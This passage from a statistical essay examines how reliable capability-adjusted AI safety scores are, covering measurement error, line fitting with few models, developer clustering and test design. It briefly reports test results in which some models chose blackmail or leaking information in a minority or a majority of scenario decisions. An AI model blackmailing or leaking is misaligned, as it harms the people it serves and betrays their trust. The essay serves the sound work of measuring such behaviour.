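where q is the covariance between the two errors. The same covariance is also part of the observed correlation, so r changes as well. For scores with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 that would have a correlation of 0.8 if their errors were independent, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between the two errors | Observed r | Actual reliability of residual | Reliability according to the formula for independent errors |
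|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The simple formula is wrong in both directions. When the two tests' errors rise and fall together, r goes up and the formula gives a lower reliability, although the residual has become more reliable. A tester who used one harness for both tests should therefore estimate the residual's reliability directly, by running both tests again under a second set of conditions, calculating new residuals, and correlating them with the original ones.

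The source of the capability score also matters. A score from a public index reflects other people's prompts and settings, so its errors are probably nearly independent of the errors in the tester's own safety score. Using it avoids a distorted r but gives up any chance that the errors will cancel in the subtraction.

### A line that is too flat

Error in the capability score also changes the line. Random error spreads the models out along the capability axis without changing their safety scores. The same rise in safety then takes place over a wider range of capability, so the fitted line is flatter than the true one. If the errors are independent,

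fitted slope = R_C × true slope

The subtraction then removes too little capability. Suppose the true slope is 0.5 and R_C is 0.80, so the fitted slope is 0.4. The residual will be, on average, 3 points too high for a model whose true capability is 30 points above average and 3 points too low for one that is 30 points below. This gives the stronger model a false 6-point advantage, which is due to capability that wasn't subtracted. If R_C is 0.95, the false advantage is 1.5 points. On tests where stronger models do worse, the bias reverses and favors the weaker model.

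No number of extra safety items would change this bias. It also recurs whenever the tester repeats the exercise, so the reliability formula counts it as a lasting difference between models.

A composite of a dozen capability benchmarks may well have a reliability (R_C) of 0.95 or more across a varied set of models, in which case the problem is small. But if the analyst fits the line only to leading models, whose true capabilities are half as spread out, the same amount of error lowers R_C from 0.95 to 0.83 and makes the line 17% too flat.

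Value-added models for teachers have the same weakness, because pupils' earlier test scores contain error. *Correcting for Test Score Measurement Error in ANCOVA Models* (Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) describes this error as typically large and regularly overlooked. *Measurement Error and Bias in Value-Added Models* (Kane, 2017) calculates that the resulting bias in a pupil's residual rises linearly with earlier achievement. For very low-scoring and very high-scoring pupils, it can be as large as half a standard deviation of true scores. These biases partly cancel in a mixed class, but they all favour a teacher who always takes the top maths group. Each AI model's residualized safety score is calculated on its own, so there is no class average to reduce the bias.

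One remedy is to measure earlier achievement better. *Reducing Bias In Observational Analyses of Education Data* (Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2012) develops a statistical correction that aims for the result a school system would get if pupils' earlier tests had infinitely many items. Schools can only approximate that result statistically. AI testers can get close to it by lengthening their capability tests, so easily produced items are a real advantage over the teacher case here. The added items must measure capability, though, and they don't remove errors caused by prompts or harnesses.

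Another remedy is to divide the fitted slope by R_C. Kane cautions that corrections of this kind need more accurate estimates of reliability than are generally available for school tests. The correction is also not always desirable. Cronbach and Furby showed that if the only data are one safety score and one capability score per model, the best linear estimate of a model's true residual is proportional to the uncorrected residual. When a model gets a very high capability score, part of that score is probably luck, so the tester should expect somewhat less safety from it than the true line would predict. The flatter, uncorrected line allows for this. A tester can therefore use the uncorrected line to look for individual models with unusual residuals, but needs the corrected slope to test whether strong models as a group have higher residuals than weak ones, because the flatter line would itself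 create a difference between the groups.

### Which capability to subtract

Even a capability score with no error would depend on which abilities the tester chose to include. None of the twelve capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues combined tests whether a model can use software tools. If a developer trains a model especially well for tool use, and that skill helps on a safety test for agents, the model will have a high residual. Cronbach and Furby listed the same possibility among their explanations for an unexpectedly large gain, since the person may have had some valuable attribute that the earlier measures missed.

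Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of scoring method matters for R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides which are unsafe. They scored the same answers from 20 models in three ways, then correlated each set of scores with the models' results on two knowledge tests, the broad MMLU and the much harder GPQA.

| Way of scoring R-Judge | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
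|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | finding unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | being right about unsafe and harmless records equally | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | recognising harmless records | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Subtracting MMLU would remove about half of the variance in the models' ranks on balanced accuracy (0.71² ≈ 0.50), while subtracting GPQA would remove about a quarter, so the same safety answers would produce different residuals depending on which benchmark is subtracted.

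How far two such residuals agree is easy to work out in a simple case. Let two capability scores, both free of error, correlate with each other at c, and let each correlate with the safety score at r. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is

(1 − 2r² + r²c) / (1 − r²)

If c is 0.9 and r is 0.8, the residuals correlate at 0.82, so many models could still change rank. Single benchmarks are much worse measures of capability than composites. With c at 0.675, the average correlation Ren and colleagues found between pairs of capability benchmarks, and r at 0.7, the residuals correlate at 0.69. Some of the disagreement between real benchmarks is noise that extra items would reduce, but a medical test and a maths test would still rank some models differently even if both had unlimited items.

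Adding benchmarks to the capability score is sensible but takes some care. Wang and colleagues tried a tool-use benchmark in a pilot and found that models scored higher for strict syntax. They describe their adjusted results as conditional on MMLU and GPQA, and any published residual should likewise be described as conditional on the benchmarks used. An analyst could also calculate residuals with several reasonable capability scores and report which models keep their ranks.

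### Tests that have little to do with capability

Supporters of residual scores can correctly answer that much of this trouble disappears when r is low, because the line then has little slope to flatten. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. At 0.4, a safety score with a reliability of 0.90 and a capability score with a reliability of 0.95 give a residual with a reliability of 0.87. The choice of capability score also hardly matters. If r is 0.3 and c is 0.9, the residuals from the two capability scores correlate at 0.99.

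But subtracting capability also changes the scores on these tests least. The tests that gave people a reason to subtract it are strongly correlated with it. With the same two reliabilities, the 82% correlation for the ETHICS benchmark would give a residual reliability of about 0.59. The −87.5% correlation for the biosecurity part of WMDP would give about 0.41, since the formula squares the correlation and the sign makes no difference.

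A low correlation is also reassuring only if the safety score is reliable. If R_S is 0.50 and the observed correlation is 0.3, the residual has a reliability of 0.45. The correlation is then low partly because the safety score is noisy, and r would rise to about 0.43 if unlimited items removed the errors in both scores.

Testers can sometimes lower r by scoring a test differently, as the R-Judge figures show. Specificity is almost unrelated to the knowledge tests, so its residual would be nearly as reliable as the score itself. However, specificity doesn't measure whether a model spots danger, so a model that labeled every record harmless would get a perfect score.

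## Too few models to fit the line between safety and capability

The reliability formula for residuals assumed that the line between safety and capability is known exactly. For teachers, the equivalent assumption is nearly true. The New York height study covered more than 360,000 pupils. If pupils' standardised scores in consecutive years correlate at 0.7, a sample that large gives the slope to within about 0.002. With 30 AI models and the same correlation, the margin of error is 0.28, so the true slope could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.98.

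Value-added systems had thousands of teachers but only about 25 pupils for each. An AI safety tester can test each model on a million questions but has only a few dozen models, so the small sample now affects the line fitted between safety and capability instead of the individual scores.

### How wrong the line can be

Suppose an analyst fits the line to a panel of N models and uses it to predict the safety score of a new one. Let σ be the residual standard deviation, which is the typical distance between a panel model's safety score and the line. Let z be the new model's capability, counted in standard deviations (SDs) above or below the panel's average. The standard error of the line at that point is

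SE(line) = σ × √(1/N + z²/(N − 1))

The 1/N term measures uncertainty about the line's height, and the other term measures uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope hardly moves the line in the middle of the panel but moves it a lot at the ends. New models are often at the top end because developers keep releasing more capable ones.

Suppose σ is 10 points and the new model is 2 SDs above the panel's average. With eight models, the square root is √(1/8 + 4/7), or 0.83, so the standard error is 8.3 points. The 95% margin is about 20 points, which is 2.45 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96 because eight models also give only a rough estimate of σ.

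| Models in the panel | 95% margin on the line at average capability | 95% margin 2 SDs above average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.7 points | 20.4 points |
| 18 | 5.0 points | 11.4 points |
| 30 | 3.7 points | 8.5 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |

With eight models in the panel, the line could easily be wrong by 12 points. A new model that scored 12 points above its prediction would look impressively safe, but the gap might come entirely from error in the line.

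More items barely help, because most of σ usually comes from real differences in safety between models of equal capability, which the residuals are meant to measure. If the choice of items contributed a standard deviation of 3 points to a σ of 10, unlimited items would lower σ to √(100 − 9), or 9.5, and the 20.4-point margin to 19.5.

Comparing two models is easier than judging one, because an error in the line's height affects both residuals equally and cancels. Only an error in the slope matters. The standard error of the gap between the residuals is σ × d/√(N − 1), where d is the difference in capability in SDs, so it is zero for two equally capable models, however small the panel. For models 1 SD apart, the 95% margin is 9.2 points with eight models in the panel and 3.8 with 30.

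### A correlation that disappeared

Correlations from small panels of models are unreliable too, even when the tests are long enough. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge's records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests resistance to harmful multi-step tasks. The rank correlation of −0.64 suggested a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

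A shortage of items can't explain the change. Wang and colleagues found that every test with enough items, including AgentHarm, which has only 44 tasks, had a split-half reliability of at least 0.96 after the standard correction for halving a test's length. When they redrew the items at random, a model in the top quarter stayed there 79 to 96% of the time, depending on the test.

They then drew random sets of seven models from the 18. In a quarter of the sets, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce if the two rankings were unrelated. Asking the original seven models unlimited questions would have made their scores more precise but probably left the false trade-off in place. The correlation across all 18 models is also uncertain, since leaving out one developer's models could move it to −0.22 or +0.39.

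The same thing happened to a correlation that an analyst would need to calculate residuals. The R-Judge score for recognising harmless records correlated with MMLU, the broad knowledge test, at 0.85 among the first nine models but at 0.16 among 20 models. Subtracting capability would have removed 72% of the variance in the models' safety ranks (0.85²) using the correlation from nine models, and less than 3% using the one from 20.

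Eighteen models are still very few. The researchers calculated that a panel of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. Gringras's generalizability coefficient for five models had such a wide interval for much the same reason.

Wang and colleagues later added more models to two of their tests. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks went from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40, and was +0.07 for the 19 new models alone. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks went from +0.08 to +0.34 with 41 models. Either change could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the change in the first correlation runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero.

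The blackmail test is also a poorer example of the problem than the others. Its two halves agreed at only 0.70 after correction, compared with 0.97 for the jailbreak test, so some of its instability may come from its scenarios.

The whole study is exploratory, as its authors acknowledge. They planned each stage after seeing the previous stage's results, and their written plans have no independent timestamps. The −0.64 may have attracted attention because it was large, and results that researchers notice for their size tend to shrink with more data. This makes the study a somewhat weaker measure of how unstable a typical small panel is, but an analyst reading a seven-model table would also notice large results.

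Other studies have equally small panels. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) scored eight models on 684 safety-critical moments in phone use. General capability correlated at 0.906 with how well the models avoided failures caused by lack of ability, but at only 0.239 with the paper's measure of safety. By the standard formula, the 95% interval for the safety correlation is about −0.56 to 0.81. The paper rightly reports the correlations only as descriptions of those eight models.

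*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) applies the same formula to a published correlation of −0.13 across 13 systems and gets an interval from about −0.64 to +0.45. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 for a correlation near zero would take almost 400 models.

### Models from the same developer

The formulas so far assume that each model is independent evidence. But a developer's models often share training data, safety methods and rules about what to refuse, so they may all lie on the same side of the line.

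Wang and colleagues had at least four models from each of six developers, enough to calculate a rank correlation between capability and safety for each developer.

| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
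| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

There are too few models to conclude that greater capability makes OpenAI's models safer and Mistral's more dangerous. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings will agree perfectly or reverse each other perfectly one time in 12. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, gives the general rule that with N models the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/N!. For Mistral's four models, that is 0.083, so even their perfect correlation of −1.00 can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

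The differences in level are better supported. Among 33 models from seven developers, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variance in models' ranks on the blackmail test and 57% on the jailbreak test, after adjustment for capability. Leaving out any one developer gave 27 to 39% on the blackmail test and 41 to 69% on the jailbreak test.

The formula for the effective number of related items shows roughly how much information is lost. Consider a sample of 30 models, five from each of six developers. If the residuals of models from the same developer correlate at 0.34, the sample gives about as much information as 30/(1 + 4 × 0.34), or about 13, independent models. At a correlation of 0.57, that falls to about nine. Even with unlimited models from the same six developers, the effective number would not exceed about 18 at the lower correlation or 11 at the higher. These figures apply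 to the height of the line. The slope loses less precision if every developer has both weak and strong models, provided that capability has the same effect on safety for all of them.

Wang and colleagues' strongest result was a correlation of +0.72 between resisting harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks, after adjusting for capability. When they resampled whole developers instead of single models, the 95% interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97, so the correlation is probably positive but its size is very uncertain.

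Grouping models by company may miss some that are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An analyst who treated them as independent would probably be counting one model twice.

A study can have a lot of data but few models. One forecasting test in *Is Capability a Liability?* has about 9,240 combinations of question and model, but only 28 models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares 20 variants of a model in 190 pairs and warns that these are not 190 independent observations, since each variant appears in 19 of them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*,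 dealt with the same problem in 703 pairs by resampling their 38 models instead of the pairs. This gives a realistic margin of error, but the study still has only 38 models.

### How many models there are

Leaderboards seem to offer much larger panels. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started with 548 entries from a public leaderboard captured in July 2026. Each entry was a model at one reasoning or effort setting, so the same model could appear several times. Of the 548, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to keep, but only 96 had scores on all twelve. When Zhu kept one entry per model, 89 models with complete scores remained.

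Those twelve benchmarks cover knowledge, coding and professional tasks. A residualized safety score also requires a safety test score for every model, and published scores have many gaps. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a collection of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, taken from papers and developers' documents, in which only about a third of the scores exist. The study found that too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. Testers can fill the gaps by running the missing tests, and an unlimited supply of items makes this easier, but they can only test models that are still available.

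There are even fewer models at the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that by the start of 2027 developers would have released about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It projected about 10 in a more cautious scenario and about 80 in a more aggressive one. These forecasts count each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, would count as one model. That may be too strict for safety comparisons, since further training can change behaviour a great deal.

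The threshold is also a generous definition of the frontier. Epoch AI separately counted how many models each year used more than a tenth of the computing power of that year's largest training run, and the historical median was three.

There are even fewer developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers. The list isn't presented as complete, but a complete one would also be short. Wang and colleagues had to include 12 developers, many of them well behind the leaders, to collect 41 models.

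### Capability and release date

Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have also had more time to work on safety. A line fitted to models from several years can't easily separate the effect of capability from the effect of that extra time. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variance in the main factor behind the benchmark scores (R² = 0.505, a correlation of about 0.71).

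Suppose that developers get better at safety training every year, so that a model 1 SD newer is g points safer, and that capability itself has no effect on safety. The newer model will also be about 0.71 SDs more capable, on average. Because newer models are both safer and more capable, the fitted line rises by 0.71g points for each SD of capability. The line therefore predicts that the newer model will be 0.71 × 0.71g, or about 0.5g, points safer. Subtracting this prediction would remove about half of a real safety improvement that capability did not cause.

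The analyst can add release date to the regression, but date and capability overlap so much that this multiplies the variance of the estimated capability slope by 1/(1 − 0.505), or about 2. Thirty models then give an estimate about as precise as 15 would if date and capability were unrelated.

Zhu's adjustment for the date trend was imprecise even with 96 configurations. Removing the trend lowered the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu kept one configuration per model, the estimated drop was 24.1 points. Zhu also cautions that the date trend includes real progress, because later models use newer data and methods.

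The benchmarks in that study don't test safety, so it shows how strongly capability correlates with release date but not how strongly safety does. In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail was different for the new models than for the older ones. That would fit a change between generations, but the two groups are small and also differ in other ways.

### How one new model changes the others' residuals

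A model's residual depends on the whole panel, so it can change even if nobody retests the model. Suppose a new model is 2 SDs above the average and scores 20 points below the old line. When the analyst refits the line with the new model included, it tilts down at the top and up at the bottom, and the existing models' residuals change as follows.

| Capability of the existing model | Change in its residual, panel of 8 | Change in its residual, panel of 30 |
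|---|---|---|
| 1 SD above average | +4.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Average | +1.5 points | +0.6 points |
| 1 SD below average | −1.9 points | −0.6 points |

In the panel of eight, the gap between a fairly strong model and a fairly weak one changes by 6.7 points, which could easily reverse their order. The new model also pulls the line towards itself. Its residual is −17.1 in the larger panel but only −11.8 in the small one, so a small panel makes an unusual model look more ordinary than it is. In a school system with thousands of teachers, one more class would hardly change anyone's score.

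Adding a model may change the capability scores too. Ren and colleagues standardised each benchmark across their panel, so the scores, such as 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B and −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B, have meaning only relative to the other models. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change the residuals, because the fitted line would adjust. But a new model also changes how much weight each benchmark gets, which can move models relative to one another.

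An analyst can prevent all this by freezing the panel, the benchmark weights and the line. Scores then stay comparable over time, but the line becomes less suitable as models improve. With a frozen panel of 30 and the same σ of 10 points, the 95% margin for a model 2 SDs above the average is 8.5 points. The margin grows to 15.7 points when new models reach 4 SDs above the average, even assuming the relationship stays linear far beyond the models used to fit it.

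### Making more of a small panel

Adding older models may only slightly reduce the margin on the line for the newest ones. The older models increase N and widen the range of capability, which both help, but they also leave the newest models further from the average. If a panel has eight frontier models and the model of interest is 0.5 SDs above their average capability, the margin is 9.8 points. If adding 22 older models puts the same model 2 SDs above the new average, the margin is still 8.5 points. To use the older models, the analyst also has to assume that the line is straight and that safety training has not changed its slope over the years.

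Open-weight models offer many more entries, with over 4,000 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and testers can keep running them for as long as they like. But *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so treating them as independent overstates precision. Open-weight models also tend to trail the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best one in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. A line fitted only to open-weight models would have to extend beyond its data to reach the newest closed models.

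A big panel can also be badly chosen. *BenchScope* (2026) found a correlation of −0.635 between a maths benchmark and a reasoning benchmark among 188 selected open-weight models, with a narrow 95% interval of −0.714 to −0.540. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.5. The selected group had a different mix of model sizes, which largely explained the reversal. The interval accounted for random sampling error but not for bias in how the models were selected.

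Training checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training, are another possible source of data points. One training run can supply dozens at different levels of capability. There seems to be no published test of this idea for residualized safety scores, and it looks weak because the checkpoints share one developer, one design and mostly the same data. If their residuals correlated at 0.9, 30 checkpoints would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent models. Many would also predate most of the model's safety training. Checkpoints could show how safety changes with capability during that run, but not what to expect from another company's model.

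Comparing models within each developer avoids some of these problems. The analyst fits a separate line for each developer, with the same slope but different heights, so differences between companies no longer distort the slope. This suits a developer that wants to know whether its new model is safer than its previous ones after allowing for capability. It is no use to a customer choosing between companies, because the separate heights absorb the difference the customer cares about. The table of six developers also gives little reason to believe that they share the same slope.

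Shrinkage, the method that school systems used for uncertain teacher scores, is more useful here. Suppose a new model's residual is +12, its safety score has no measurement error, and true residuals vary between models with an SD of 10. For a model 2 SDs above the average, the line's error variance is about 70 with a panel of eight and 17 with a panel of 30. The best estimate of the model's true residual is then 12 × 100/170, or about 7 points, with the small panel and about 10 with the larger one. Residuals shrink more for models far from the average than for models near it, so this can change a ranking, whereas shrinking every score by the same factor cannot.

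Shrinkage can also help with slopes that differ between developers, by pulling each developer's slope towards the average. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the true slopes vary, which half a dozen developers are too few to estimate precisely. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues had thousands of models from which to estimate how much the effect of model size on capability scores varies. With raw benchmark scores, the slope varied so much between settings that its standard deviation was almost as large as its average. The slope was much steadier when they replaced the raw scores with a statistical estimate of each model's general ability. Careful statistical modelling of the scores can therefore remove a lot of apparent variation, but nobody has shown this for safety scores, where the panels of models are a hundred times smaller.

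When possible, it is best to compare models of nearly equal capability. Their predicted safety is then nearly the same whichever line is fitted, so the difference between their safety scores is almost exactly the difference between their residuals. Choosing models released at about the same time also solves most of the date problem, and Zhu recommends this for buyers comparing current models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with very few independent groups of models to present their results only as comparisons of the tested models, and a matched comparison requires no stronger claim.

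In Wang and colleagues' data, three models with similar capability scores behaved very differently: o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Each figure comes from 100 decisions and has a standard error of at most about 5 points, so the gaps are far too large to be sampling noise. But the 100 decisions were 25 runs of each of four versions of the scenarios. Testing whether the same order holds elsewhere would require new scenarios, not more runs or more models.

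## How far unlimited items raise reliability, with all errors counted

A real safety score contains errors from items, prompts and judges. The following invented variances, for a test scored from 0 to 100, show how these errors combine.

| Source | Variance (squared points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | 36 | 6 points |
| One item | 1,600 | 40 points |
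| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12 | 3.5 points |
| Model-by-judge interaction | 6 | 2.4 points |

The item figure is the variance of a single pass-or-fail mark for a model that is safe 80% of the time. With n items spread over p prompts, and j judges marking every answer,

error variance = 1,600/n + 12/p + 6/j

With 50 items, one prompt and one judge, the error variance is 32 + 12 + 6, or 50, so reliability is 36/(36 + 50), or 0.42. With 500 items, the item term falls from 32 to 3.2 and reliability rises to 0.63. With unlimited items, the item term falls to zero and reliability is 36/54, or 0.67.

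Now subtract capability. Suppose that safety and capability would correlate at 0.8 if both were measured perfectly, and that the capability score has a reliability (R_C) of 0.95. Noise in both scores lowers the observed correlation r, so that

r² = 0.8² × R_S × R_C

With 500 items, one prompt and one judge, R_S is 0.63 and r² is 0.38. The residual formula then gives a reliability of 0.37.

| Design | Error variance | Reliability of safety score | Reliability of residual |
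|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 50.0 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 500 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 21.2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 18.0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 500 items, 4 prompts, 3 judges | 8.2 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited items, 4 prompts, 3 judges | 5.0 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The residuals are less reliable because subtracting capability leaves only about 13 of the 36 units of lasting variance but all of the safety score's error.

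With one prompt and one judge, going from 500 items to an unlimited number raises the residual's reliability by only 0.04. Spreading the same 500 items over four prompts and using three judges raises it by 0.21, which takes three times as much marking but no more answers from the model. The 0.41 in the third row is close to the reliability of one year's value-added score for a Florida middle school teacher. Extra prompts and judges help for the same reason that extra years of data made teachers' scores more reliable.

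The residual can reach a reliability of 0.80, but this requires, for example, 5,000 items, 12 prompts and eight judges. Even if the safety score were measured without error, noise in the capability score would limit the residual's reliability to 0.92.

### When items are the bottleneck after all

In this example, with one prompt and one judge, items cause more than half of the error if there are fewer than 89 of them. With four prompts and three judges, the threshold is 320. Many tests of AI agents are shorter than that, because each task can take hours and needs its own simulated environment. With 40 tasks, adding three prompts and two judges raises the safety score's reliability only from 0.38 to 0.44, while increasing the number of tasks to 400 with the original prompt and judge raises it to 0.62.

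Adding items also raises reliability most when the testing conditions hardly affect the ranking. If a program marks the answers and clear instructions have reduced the model-by-prompt variance to 1, reliability is 0.52 with 50 items, 0.90 with 500 and 0.97 with an unlimited number.

Measuring rare failures reliably takes far more items. If models fail about 0.1% of the time, and their true rates differ with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, a test of 500 items has a reliability of 0.11 even if prompts and judges add no error. With 40,000 items, it is 0.91.

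Other changes to the assumptions make items less useful. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the lasting variance is 9 instead of 36, so unlimited items under one prompt and one judge give a reliability of 0.33. If the items come from 20 templates and marks within a template correlate at 0.1, an unlimited supply is equivalent to 200 independent items, and reliability falls from the table's 0.67 to 0.58.

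### The line as a separate margin

All the reliabilities above are calculated as if the line relating safety to capability were known exactly. Suppose the tester fits the line to 30 models, then calculates the residual of a new model whose capability is 2 standard deviations above their average. With 500 items, four prompts and three judges, errors in the new model's own scores give its residual a 95% margin of about 6.0 points. Uncertainty about the line adds a separate margin of about 4.0 points. Unlimited items would reduce these margins to 4.8 and 3.7 points. If the tester fitted the line to only eight models, the margin from the line would be 9.6 points with 500 items and 8.9 with unlimited items.

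True residuals in this example have a standard deviation of only 3.6 points, so these margins are wide. A new model with a residual of +5 could easily be ordinary.

Reporting the two margins separately is better than merging them. The error in the line cancels when someone compares two equally capable models, so a merged margin would make that comparison look less certain than it is.

### Which score each decision needs

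How much of this error matters depends on what the tester wants to estimate. For items, the tester can estimate either benchmark accuracy, which covers one fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Keller and colleagues drew this distinction in NIST report AI 800-3 (February 2026).

The two kinds of accuracy need different error bars. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the marks by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, this calculation is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes question noise.

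NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, for model m and question i,

log(p/(1 − p)) = aₘ + dᵢ

Here p is the chance of a correct or safe answer, aₘ is the model's ability and dᵢ is how easy the question is. The analyst treats the d values as random draws from a population of questions. A model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance on an average question and a 55% chance on one with a d of −2. The analyst averages p over the whole spread of d to get generalized accuracy.

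Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, its estimates were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of d, though the method offers some ways to check them.

The statistical model also separates question noise from answer noise. Some of the tested models averaged roughly 83% both on reasoning questions about tables of data and on questions about whether arguments are valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their results varied more between table questions. Repeating questions would therefore help more with the arguments than with the tables. The estimates of d can also help identify faulty questions, which is useful when a program has written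 10,000 of them and nobody has read them all.

None of this accounts for prompts or judges unless the analyst adds terms for them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) adds similar terms, for modality and search, to its models of two safety benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench. The models also include a separate random term for each question so that repeated answers to one question don't count as independent evidence.

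NIST's distinction also applies to testing conditions. If a company will use a model with only one system prompt, differences in how well that prompt suits each model are part of what the company wants to know. In the example, the 12 units of model-by-prompt variance then count as real differences. With 500 items and one judge, the same data give the safety score a reliability of 48/57.2, or 0.84, instead of 0.63, but the higher figure applies only to claims about the models under that prompt.

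| Decision | What to estimate | Prompts, scaffolds and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Did an update change behaviour on our standard test? | Change in benchmark accuracy | The same for both versions |
| Is this product safe enough to release? | Generalized safe rate, without subtracting capability | The product's own prompt and scaffold; several judges or human labels |
| Which of two products is safer? | Difference in generalized safe rates on shared items | Each product's own prompt and scaffold; the same judges for both |
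| Is this model safer than its capability predicts? | Residual, with a separate margin for the line | A varied sample of all three |
| Does a disastrous behaviour ever occur? | Upper limit on the failure rate | Each realistic condition reported separately |

Only one of these decisions calls for a residualized safety score, and it is the one that requires the widest sample of conditions.

### From a pilot to a design

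A tester can replace the invented variances with measured ones by running a small crossed pilot, in which every model answers under every prompt and every judge marks every answer. The method comes from generalizability theory, one of three main approaches to measurement error that Lee and Harris (2025) cover in *Reliability in educational measurement*. Solomon Messing adapts it to AI tests in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. He advises testers to vary whatever would vary in actual use and to start with a broad set of plausible judges.

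The pilot has to include several models, because a change in one model's score across prompts can't show whether the prompt changes the ranking.

A tester should read a sample of the answers before estimating anything. In his MMLU experiment, Messing tried a fifth prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they gave one. He excluded that prompt, but scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error variance from under 3% to 70%. A tester might then have spent most of the budget on a problem that one line of instructions would fix.

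Adding items makes the pilot more precise. In the example, if ten models answer under four prompts with one judge, and each prompt has its own 50 questions, the estimate of the model-by-prompt variance would be about 12 with a standard error of 12, which is close to useless. The standard error falls to about 5.4 with 200 questions per prompt and to 3.3 with unlimited questions. Reducing it further takes more models or prompts. Using the same questions under every prompt also helps, because a model's particular strengths and weaknesses on those questions then largely cancel.

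The next step is to calculate which change removes the most error for its cost. These are the options in the example, which starts with 500 items, one prompt and one judge.

| Change | Fall in error variance from 500 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | Fall in error variance from 500 items, 4 prompts, 3 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Double the items | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Double the prompts | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Double the judges | 3.0 | 1.0 |

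At first, adding prompts clearly raises reliability the most for the effort, especially since splitting the existing items between two templates requires no extra answers. After a few rounds of additions, adding items becomes worthwhile again. The best design therefore keeps the error terms roughly in balance, with more of whatever is easiest to add. These figures overstate the gain from judges that favour the same models. If the judges' leanings correlated at 0.39, as the errors of Kohli's judges did, the three judges would count as about 1.7 independent ones, and reliability would be 0.79 instead of 0.81.

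Some evidence suggests that this procedure works. Messing compared three ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, where the right answers are known. Asking each question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the pilot's projections, which favoured new questions first, then new prompts once the questions ran out. In simulations under the default assumptions, the method always picked the best single change, but the simulations used the same kind of model that the method assumes.

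Some conditions have too few versions to estimate a variance reliably, so a tester with only two scaffolds, for example, should publish both scores. Gringras took the same approach to choices in the analysis, recalculating the effect of the map-reduce scaffold under 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers. The scaffold lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%.

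For a residualized score, the pilot should also repeat the capability test under each prompt. The tester can then calculate the residuals separately for each set of conditions and see how well they agree.

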